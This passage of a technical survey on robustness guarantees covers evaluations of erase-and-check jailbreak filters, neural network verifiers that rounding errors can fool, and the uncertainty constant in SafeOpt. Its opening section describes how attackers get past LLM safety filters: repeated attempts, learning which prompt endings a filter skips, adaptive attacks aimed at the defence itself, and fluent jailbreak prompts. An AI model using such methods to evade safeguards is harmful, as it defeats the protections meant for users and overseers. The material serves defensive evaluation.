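RandEC draws a new sample for each prompt, so an attacker who fails can try again with a new chance of success. For a request that the filter catches in its plain form, the floor allows a success rate of up to 70% on one attempt, 91% within two and 97% within three. Even if RandEC detected 90% of attempts, an attacker with ten independent attempts would get through at least once 65% of the time. Fixing the sample in advance would be worse, because an attacker who learned which remainders RandEC skips could reduce the floor to zero by choosing an ending of the right length.

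The floor is more useful if the operator suspends an account at the first flagged prompt. An attacker who needs ten harmful prompts to pass in a row then succeeds at most 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The first prompt may still have a 70% chance of passing.

Repeated attempts also helped attackers in measurements on other filters, but by very different amounts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one type of attack got past a filter and obtained a harmful answer from the chatbot Vicuna 25% of the time on a single attempt and 60% over repeated attempts. With another type of attack on the same filter and chatbot, the rate rose only from 2% to 3%. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to a detection rate of 93%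 per attempt, close to what Kumar and colleagues measured for RandEC and GreedyEC.

### Attackers who adapt

Filters do well against attacks not designed to beat them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested eight types of attack and found that existing filters easily detected even some that succeed over 90% of the time on unfiltered models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a benchmark in which erase-and-check looked like the most solid defence, although one attack still had some success on every model. The benchmark reused attack texts prepared against undefended models, which the thesis calls possibly the simplest kind of test.

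Refusal rates can fall sharply when the attacker targets the defence as well as the model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* tested this on four defences that involve no randomness. When the attack algorithm targeted the undefended model, the defended models refused between 70% and 100% of the harmful requests. When the same algorithm targeted the whole defended system, with full access to it, they refused at most 2%. The four did not include erase-and-check or its shortcuts, but GreedyEC also involves no randomness, and its 94% comes from the easier test, in which the attack targets only the undefended model.

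Defences that alter the prompt at random still had refusal rates between 62% and 88% in the harder test. The same paper warns against trusting these figures, because randomness can make successful attacks hard to find without making them rare. A high detection rate for RandEC under a stronger attack would need the same caution. For RandEC, failed attacks now give an upper limit on robustness of about 90%, and a proof gives a lower limit of about 30%.

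Developers rely on measured defences anyway, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes combining several as increasingly common. It also finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that worst-case robustness has improved slowly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually thorough tests of the filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. Paid participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. They sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of the filters without finding one. Experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Over 1,700 hours of attempts against the final version produced none. This is much better evidence than a test with one known attack, because the participants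 could adapt, but the results for the earlier version show that a long run of failed attacks can end when more capable attackers try.

Some newer guardrails come with a proof about average performance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proves a limit on how many attacks a chatbot acting as a judge will miss. The paper acknowledges that this limit holds only while attacks come from the same mix as the calibration data, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The erase-and-check theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses the added tokens.

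Erase-and-check requires added tokens to delete. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the full suffix method on 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent text, with the harmful intent running through the whole prompt. No deletion turns such a prompt back into a plain harmful request. Across six chatbots, the attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without any defence and 13.16% with the method, whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens.

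The averages are similar, but success fell from 56% to 43% on one model and rose from 0% to 11% on another. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a chatbot more compliant, so something else, perhaps variation between runs, must explain at least the rise. It is more telling that deleting more tokens made no difference and that all the remainders of any one prompt received the same verdict. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the prompts don't satisfy its premise. The attackers didn't even have to know which defence they faced.

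## Neural network verifiers: real-number proofs run on rounded arithmetic

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a chosen region. The region might contain every version of a photograph in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 1%. Unlike randomized smoothing, which only counts a network's answers to noisy copies of an input, a verifier works through the network's weights layer by layer, and its guarantee allows no probability of failure. But the proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round most of the numbers they handle, which affects both the network and the program that verifies it.

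### How a verifier reaches its answer

A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the score of the original answer minus the best score among the other classes, so the answer stays the same while the margin is above zero. A verifier computes a lower limit on the margin over the whole region and returns "safe" if that limit is above zero.

The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each neuron's output from the ranges in the previous layer. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. The true minimum is 0.5, because at least one neuron always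 outputs zero.

Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the region. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same bound holds on the other half, so the whole region is safe. More refined bound propagation methods, such as CROWN, bound each neuron with a formula in x instead of a plain range. Here max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two limits always add up to 1, which proves a margin of at least 0.5 without splitting. The strongest verifiers combine such formulas with branch-and-bound.

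Large networks can need an enormous number of splits, and a verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown". This can make it considerably less useful but not unsound, because soundness concerns only the regions it declares safe. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports a test in which α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% for one network. For that network, the results show only that the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer is between 60% and 75%.

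### Rounding opens two gaps

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right but 1, the correct answer, if the computer subtracts first. The result can also depend on the format's precision. From left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations, points out that on some systems the order varies between runs.

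Rounding errors in a verifier's own arithmetic may lead it to declare an unsafe region safe. For example, it may compute a minimum margin of 0.0000001 when the exact value is slightly negative. Programmers can prevent this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one.

Even if the verifier's arithmetic is perfect, its proof is correct for the real-valued network, but the deployed network computes slightly different scores because of rounding. If the exact margin falls to 10⁻⁷ somewhere in the region and rounding shifts the deployed margin by 10⁻⁶, the deployed network's answer can change there.

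Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the network can produce where it is deployed.

Researchers have found false guarantees of both kinds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found images that a verifier had declared robust, and permitted alterations to them that changed the deployed network's answer. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues misled verifiers through numerical errors in the optimisation software that some of them use. Jin and colleagues attacked certified radii on a network that reads handwritten digits, succeeding up to 15% of the time,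 and showed that subtracting a small constant from each radius is not a reliable remedy.

### Bounds that hold for one order of addition

Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds can miss the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds computed for one order of addition can miss the result of another. The sum above shows how. A verifier that follows the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ has to round at the first step, because 2⁵³ + 1 lies between the two nearest available numbers, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Its final range, 0 to 2, contains both possible results. If it follows the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it never rounds, and its range contains only the number 1. That is the exact sum, but a deployed network that adds in the other order gets 0.

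Their proposition is that if a system may add numbers in any order, the bounds always fail in this way for some input and some order. Simple rules for choosing the order don't solve this. For example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives it is NP-hard. The problem disappears if the deployed network always uses the same known order, precision and rounding rule, and the verifier follows them exactly.

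Szász and colleagues also tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks designed to behave differently depending on where they run. Every configuration failed at least two of the four tests, declaring some images safe although the network could give a different answer when deployed. All ten failed the test that changed the precision, in which the network classified 98% of images correctly at one precision and 0.1% at the other. All ten also failed the hardest test of addition order, though the wrong answers that were possible in theory did not occur in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

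*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides evidence of how often rounding invalidates a guarantee for an ordinary network, which networks designed to mislead a verifier cannot show. Murray examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so its arithmetic was not in doubt. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray took every test image that the certifier had passed at the usual radius, searched within that radius for another image that the 32-bit network classified differently, and found none. False certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

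Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger. The three networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, could not detect the change. This time the search refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, and it may have missed others.

The risk from rounding therefore depends heavily on where the weights come from. A company that trained its own network probably faces little risk at ordinary radii and 32-bit precision, if Murray's three networks are typical. But as Jia and Rinard point out, a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. That supplier could have chosen the weights to exploit rounding.

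### Known answers as a test of verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Someone can expose a false "safe" result only by finding an input in the region that changes the network's answer, and on hard problems nobody may find one. At VNN-COMP 2023, an annual competition between verifiers, the Marabou team reported every problem in one set as safe, and no other team found a counterexample. Marabou's claims later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

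In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode and offer a test in which the counterexamples are known in advance. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks everywhere else, and kept 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier is certainly wrong if it declares the region around any of these counterexamples safe.

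The test exposed false claims by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, on five of the 26 networks. Marabou declared 29 of the 30 planted cases safe on three networks, for reasons that remain unknown. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library they both use, auto_LiRPA, and not from rounding. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library calculated bounds as if the averaging window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Comparing the two verifiers' results would not have revealed the error, because both made it. The library's developers have since fixed it.

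The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark obtains known answers another way, by translating 100 random logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and a network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. The benchmark also catches verifiers that report violations that don't exist.

### What the 2026 competition counted

VNN-COMP 2026 gave its 13 verifiers up to 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150, so guessing would pay only for a team that was right more than 15 times out of 16. The results for seven of them were:

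| Verifier | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Total solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The total that Ladner and colleagues call "instances verified" includes both proofs of safety and counterexamples. The last column combines false claims of safety with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for example, blames the tool's poor result partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors waste time but don't make anyone trust an unsafe network, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors could include many fewer than 94 false proofs.

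The number of false proofs could also be larger than the error count. When verifiers disagreed, the organisers accepted the claim of a violation only if it came with a valid counterexample, so a false "safe" answer counted as correct if no competitor found one. The organisers plan to explore scoring against known answers where these exist, but SAT ReLU and the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which have known answers, together make up only 160 of the 3,373 problems. The error count is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of false proofs, so nobody can use it directly to work out how much less to trust a verifier's "safe" answers.

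A low count of recorded errors doesn't establish that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and returns "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet it had only two recorded errors. The second-placed verifier, vibecheck, had none. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which shows that a competitive verifier no longer takes years to write. A clean record is encouraging, but it can't replace examining the method or the code.

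The absence of errors also doesn't show that a verifier accounts for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, treat the CROWN family's bounds on the exact output as correct. PyRAT does round outward, but its developers now promise this only for calculations on CPUs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU that year. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, so some of its newer results may lack this protection.

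The organisers also changed how they deal with rounding in counterexamples. Previously, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted region, within a fixed tolerance, which effectively enlarged the region. If a network was safe for pixel changes of up to 1% but not for slightly larger ones, one verifier could prove it safe, another could submit a counterexample with changes just over 1%, and both could count as correct.

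Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the rule being tested, the counterexample is valid and overturns any claim of safety. If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the rule, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but verifiers that answered "safe" lose nothing. This scoring prevents a correct proof from being marked wrong because of a tolerance. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so borderline cases could have different results on another system.

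### Allowing for rounding in the deployed network

A verifier can protect the deployed network by demanding a larger margin, much as a factory with an inaccurate gauge tests its valves at a higher pressure. The certifier that Murray examined passes an input if

margin > Lε,

where ε is the radius and L is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. Murray's own version requires

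margin > Lε + E,

where E is a proved limit on the combined effect of rounding at the original input and at any other input within the radius. This restores a guarantee for the deployed network, but fewer inputs pass. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found for the other certifier.

The stricter test reduced the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 network, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Murray raised it to 33% by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and using the results to tighten E. Each input took at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

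ERAN, an older verifier that also models rounding, performed much worse in 32-bit arithmetic. It certified correct answers for 90% of images on one network and for at most 0.02% on the other four that Murray compared. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither program certified anything, because the possible rounding errors were too large.

Standard limits on rounding error also avoid the problem of addition order. When a computer adds three numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, every order must therefore give a result within about 4 of the exact answer, 1. The actual results are 0 or 1, depending on the order, so the limit is wider than necessary. Murray builds on limits of this kind, though the theory assumes standard rounding after each operation and leaves out some specialised hardware and combined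 operations.

An engineer can also avoid the problem by building the network with whole-number arithmetic, such as fixed-point. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, provided no intermediate result is too large for the format. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard recommend networks with low-precision weights for a similar reason. The verifier has to analyse the converted network, since a proof about the original may not hold for its rounded copy.

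The conversion need not make verification fundamentally harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that the problem stays in NP for the usual linear rules about a network's output, as it does with exact arithmetic. This result concerns only worst-case growth, so a practical verifier could still be much slower. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes the existing remedies, including low-precision networks and exact arithmetic, as far too inefficient for practical use. Murray's running times are strong evidence against that claim for small, fully connected networks, but they leave the question open for larger ones, such as a competition network with 138 million weights.

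A third option is to make the deployed network add in the same order every time, so that a verifier can reproduce that order. *TAO* describes software that does this or records rounding decisions for exact replay, but reports that these methods are significantly slower and take substantial engineering work. Its own protocol instead accepts small differences between machines. It combines proved error limits with tighter thresholds based on measured errors, which reintroduce an unproved step.

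### Checking the proof instead of the program

A user can check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim of safety is harder to check because it covers every input in a region. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce a proof of such claims that a separate program can check.

The proof follows the splits the verifier made. For each final piece of the region, it gives weights for combining the network's equations and limits into a contradiction. Suppose a violation would require x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2. Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts the third, so that piece contains no violation. The checker only has to repeat such additions and confirm that the pieces cover the whole region. If rounding led the verifier to report "safe" wrongly, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

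This reduces how much software users have to trust. Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving them correct is usually impractical, whereas a proof checker can be small and simple. The checker must also be correct, but Marabou's original one was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language that also supports mathematical proof, and proves that the new checker is sound.

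The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof of safety may need a separate argument for each of a vast number of cases. If every safe network had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal coNP, which most experts doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

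Requiring a verifier to produce proofs can also prevent it from using the shortcuts that make it fast. One shortcut is to analyse a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), proposes one proof that the simpler network is safe and another that its outputs include all of the original's, though they describe the work as preliminary.

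*TorchLean* (2026) addresses mistakes in translating a network from one program to another. It defines the network once in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and uses that definition to both run and verify it. Its core includes proved rules for interval bounds. A proved rule for each type of layer would have prevented the averaging error in auto_LiRPA.

Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to make proofs of safety compulsory. Such proofs would catch both programming errors and rounding errors in the verifier, including the false claims that no competitor can refute today. They alone would not cover rounding in the deployed network. The certifier that Murray refuted already had a machine-checked proof and exact arithmetic, but its theorem was about a network that computes with real numbers. To cover the deployed network, a proof has to show that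 the margin stays above the largest possible rounding error, not just above zero.

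## SafeOpt: a valid uncertainty bound replaced by a constant

An engineer tuning a robot's controller has to learn how well each setting works by trying it, because the engineer has no description of the robot comparable to the weights a neural network verifier can read. Some settings make the robot unstable, and trying one can destroy it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses which settings to try and comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1−δ, every trial will be safe. The proof depends on a number, β, that sets the width of the method's error margins. A formula gives valid values of β, but nearly all implementations use a constant such as 2 instead.

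### Choosing trials that should be safe

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. The researchers wanted the drone to move one metre sideways quickly and smoothly. Two numbers in its controller, called gains, determine how strongly it reacts to its distance from the target and to its own speed. The researchers allowed 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that would certainly crash the drone, and started from one that was stable but performed poorly.

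SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each setting x a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly performance at two settings should be correlated, usually based on the distance between them.

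Suppose the model initially predicts a performance of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1, and the first trial gives 1 with negligible noise. At a nearby setting that has a correlation of 0.9 with the tested one, the prediction becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. At a more distant setting with a correlation of 0.5, the prediction becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation is still about 0.87.

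SafeOpt assumes that the true performance lies within μ(x) ± βσ(x). If performance below 0 is unsafe and β is 2, the nearby setting is barely acceptable because the lower end of its range is 0.03, while the distant one is unacceptable because its range extends down to −1.23.

The original method also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings. It declares a new setting x′ safe if some setting x that it already considers safe satisfies

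μ(x) − βσ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two and h is the lowest acceptable performance. If the lower end of the range at x is 0.6 above h and L is 3, every setting within a distance of 0.2 is safe. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt considers those that could turn out to be the best or could reveal more safe settings, and tries the one with the widest range. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out L and used the lower end of each range directly.

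The theorem assumes that the first setting is safe, that L is correct and that large measurement errors are rare. It also assumes that β is large enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, the ranges contain the true performance at every setting after every trial. If the ranges do contain it, every setting that SafeOpt declares safe is safe.

### What a valid β requires

Two standard deviations cover a single normally distributed quantity about 95% of the time. SafeOpt needs much more than this, because one wrong range among thousands can lead to an unsafe trial. The robot is also a fixed object, not a random draw from the engineer's model, so the model's own probabilities don't show how often the ranges are right. A valid choice is

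β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R is a bound on the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, and the matrix K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of settings tried so far. The computer can calculate the second term once the engineer supplies R.

The difficulty is B, an upper limit on the norm of the performance function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how large and irregular a function is by the standards of the kernel. For example, suppose a function equals 0 at one setting and 1 at another. If the kernel gives the two settings a correlation of 0.5, the norm is at least 1.15. If the correlation is 0.99, the norm is at least 7.1, because the function changes sharply where the kernel implies it should hardly change.

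*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a simpler bound for measurements without noise. The prediction error at any setting is at most the RKHS norm multiplied by a computable quantity that plays the role of σ. The data determine σ, but turning it into a limit on the actual error requires the norm.

### Why implementations use 2, 3 or 4

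Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, and other teams have used 3 or 4. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation use a constant β. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues say they know of no application that first determined a bound on the norm.

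Older formulas for β were hard to evaluate and gave very wide ranges. Even with a better formula, a large norm makes SafeOpt extremely cautious. In the example above, the method can move to any setting whose correlation with the first is at least 0.894 when β = 2, but at least 0.995 when β = 10. For a common bell-shaped kernel, raising β from 2 to 10 reduces the first step to about a fifth of its length.

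The constant keeps a guarantee for sufficiently simple functions. The second term of the formula is never negative, so a valid β is at least the norm bound B. If the noise never exceeds 0.01, λ is also 0.01, δ is 1% and the engineer plans 20 trials, the second term stays below about 1, so β = 2 is valid for any function with a norm up to about 1. This much is proved, but it only helps an engineer who knows that the norm is that small. Choosing a constant β means implicitly guessing a bound on the norm.

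### How often the constant fails

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, for which they knew the norm and could detect every violation. They generated 100 functions of a single input, each with a norm of 10, and set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. They gave the algorithm a slope limit 10% above the steepest slope they measured, then ran each version of the method 10,000 times per function, with new random noise each time.

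One version used β = 2. The others, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, used the valid formula with δ = 0.01 and different values of B. The last row shows LoSBO, their alternative method, which doesn't use β to decide what is safe.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
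| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is measured from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

With β = 2, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. With the valid formula and the correct norm, no run on any function did, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed 100 such runs per function. The formula is clearly conservative. As a result, in 30% of runs the method couldn't classify any new setting as safe and never started.

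The theorem allows at most 1% of runs to be unsafe on each function. With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, more than 13 times that limit. The unsafe rate across all 100 functions is misleading here because it was only 0.859%, which is below the limit. The worst function accounted for about a sixth of all the unsafe runs.

### A test of the ranges themselves

In a separate experiment, Fiedler and colleagues checked how often the ranges with β = 2 fail to contain the true function, whether or not this leads to an unsafe trial. They again used 100 functions with a norm of 10, defined between −2 and 2. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted the model to each data set and checked the range at a fine grid of points. On average, the function left the range somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation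 of 3,882 across functions.

The standard deviation is larger than the average, so the functions had very different failure rates. If 27 functions had always failed and the other 73 never had, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450, the maximum possible with this average. The observed standard deviation is close enough to that maximum that at most about 30 of the functions could have had failure rates between 20% and 80%, so the average of 27% describes few of them. An engineer with one robot may face a function for which the ranges fail almost never or almost always, and β = 2 doesn't indicate which.

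The design of the test probably explains much of this spread. All the measurements were taken at inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the model returns to its initial prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so its range for the function's value is −2 to 2 whatever the measurements were. A function that exceeds 2 there fails with every data set, while one that stays well within the limits rarely fails. SafeOpt mostly tries settings close to earlier ones, where the ranges are more reliable, which may be why the average share of unsafe runs was only 4%.

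### The exact formula relies on an unknown norm

Real-β-SafeOpt calculates β as the proof requires instead of using a constant. But its guarantee holds only if the true norm is no larger than B, and the run with B = 2.5 shows what can happen when it is larger. The researchers knew the true norm because they had built the functions themselves. For a real robot, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider it currently impossible to derive a reliable bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Even with the exact formula, the guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

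Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Wenzel and colleagues explain that a finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm, because the function could contain a narrow spike between any two measured points. If an engineer deliberately chooses a large B, the method may do nothing. Setting B to twice the correct norm stopped 68% of the runs before they began. Engineers also can't easily tell which values are large, since nobody has an intuition for whether the norm of a drone's performance function is closer to 5 or 500.

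The norm also depends on the kernel, so a valid β requires a suitable kernel. Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a kernel whose length scale, the distance over which performance can change substantially, was four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but either is far above the 1% limit.

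Newer theorems still rely on the same premise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers many kinds of measurement noise but assumes a known norm. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), on robots that collect data while operating, assumes a known limit on the norm for each part of the robot's dynamics.

### LoSBO separates safety from exploration

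SafeOpt uses β both to decide which settings are safe and to choose which of them to try. Fiedler and colleagues separated these decisions in LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation). The Gaussian process still helps choose the next trial, but it does not affect which settings count as safe.

To decide what is safe, LoSBO uses only the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at setting x with measured performance y, it declares every setting x′ safe for which

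y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, because the measurement can be too high by at most E. Moving from x to x′ can lower the performance by at most L·d(x, x′), so the performance at x′ is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h. Every later setting is therefore safe if the first one is. Unlike SafeOpt's, this guarantee has no failure probability.

LoSBO can therefore use β = 2 without any risk to safety, as Fiedler and colleagues did. A poorly chosen constant may make LoSBO explore badly, but it will not lead it to try an unsafe setting. In their experiments, LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start. However, SafeOpt's proof about finding the best reachable setting no longer applies, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could explore poorly in some unusual cases.

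The separation also makes the search method easy to change. SafeOpt must check a grid of settings, which is impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues combined LoSBO's safety rule with a standard search method that needs no grid, and tested the result on functions with up to ten inputs. The safety proof is unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the search chooses among the safe settings.

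LoSBO's zero unsafe runs follow from its theorem, because the researchers calculated L from the true functions. The experiment measures how well the method explores, not whether engineers can find a correct L. Menn and colleagues suggest finding L through simulations or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes. Stenger and colleagues warn that finding such a limit is not trivial. Engineers could measure slopes on the robot itself, but those trials would already have to be safe.

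Slopes can also be much steeper near the edge of the safe region than inside it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. An engineer who estimated the slope from stable settings alone would greatly underestimate how steep it is near the edge.

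The noise limit is also a stronger assumption than SafeOpt's, because normally distributed errors have no maximum. LoSBO can still have a probabilistic guarantee with such errors. To keep the total failure probability to 1% over 20 trials, the engineer can allow each measurement a 0.05% chance of being too high by more than E, which means setting E to about 3.3 standard deviations of the noise.

These premises can still be wrong, but engineers can understand and argue about them. Hardly anyone could judge whether a robot's performance function has an RKHS norm below 10, but someone who knows the robot can judge whether a small change in one gain could double its tracking error.

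### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues object that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm. They keep the valid formula for β and estimate the norm during tuning. After each trial, their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It sorts the norms, discards up to about 78 of the largest, and uses the largest of the rest as B. (A neural network can raise this value but plays no part in the guarantee.)

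The reasoning is similar to that behind the forecaster's error margin in conformal prediction. If the robot's true performance function comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 random ones, its norm is unlikely to be among the very largest. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that all trials are safe. This bound holds with 99% confidence over the draw of the random sample. Most of the allowed failure probability comes from the norm estimate, which may be too low 10% of the time.

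The method assumes that the random functions and the true function come from the same distribution, rather than assuming a known norm. Nobody can check either assumption for a real robot. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution they chose approximates nature's. If the robot behaves more irregularly than their random functions, the estimate can be too low and the 89% no longer applies.

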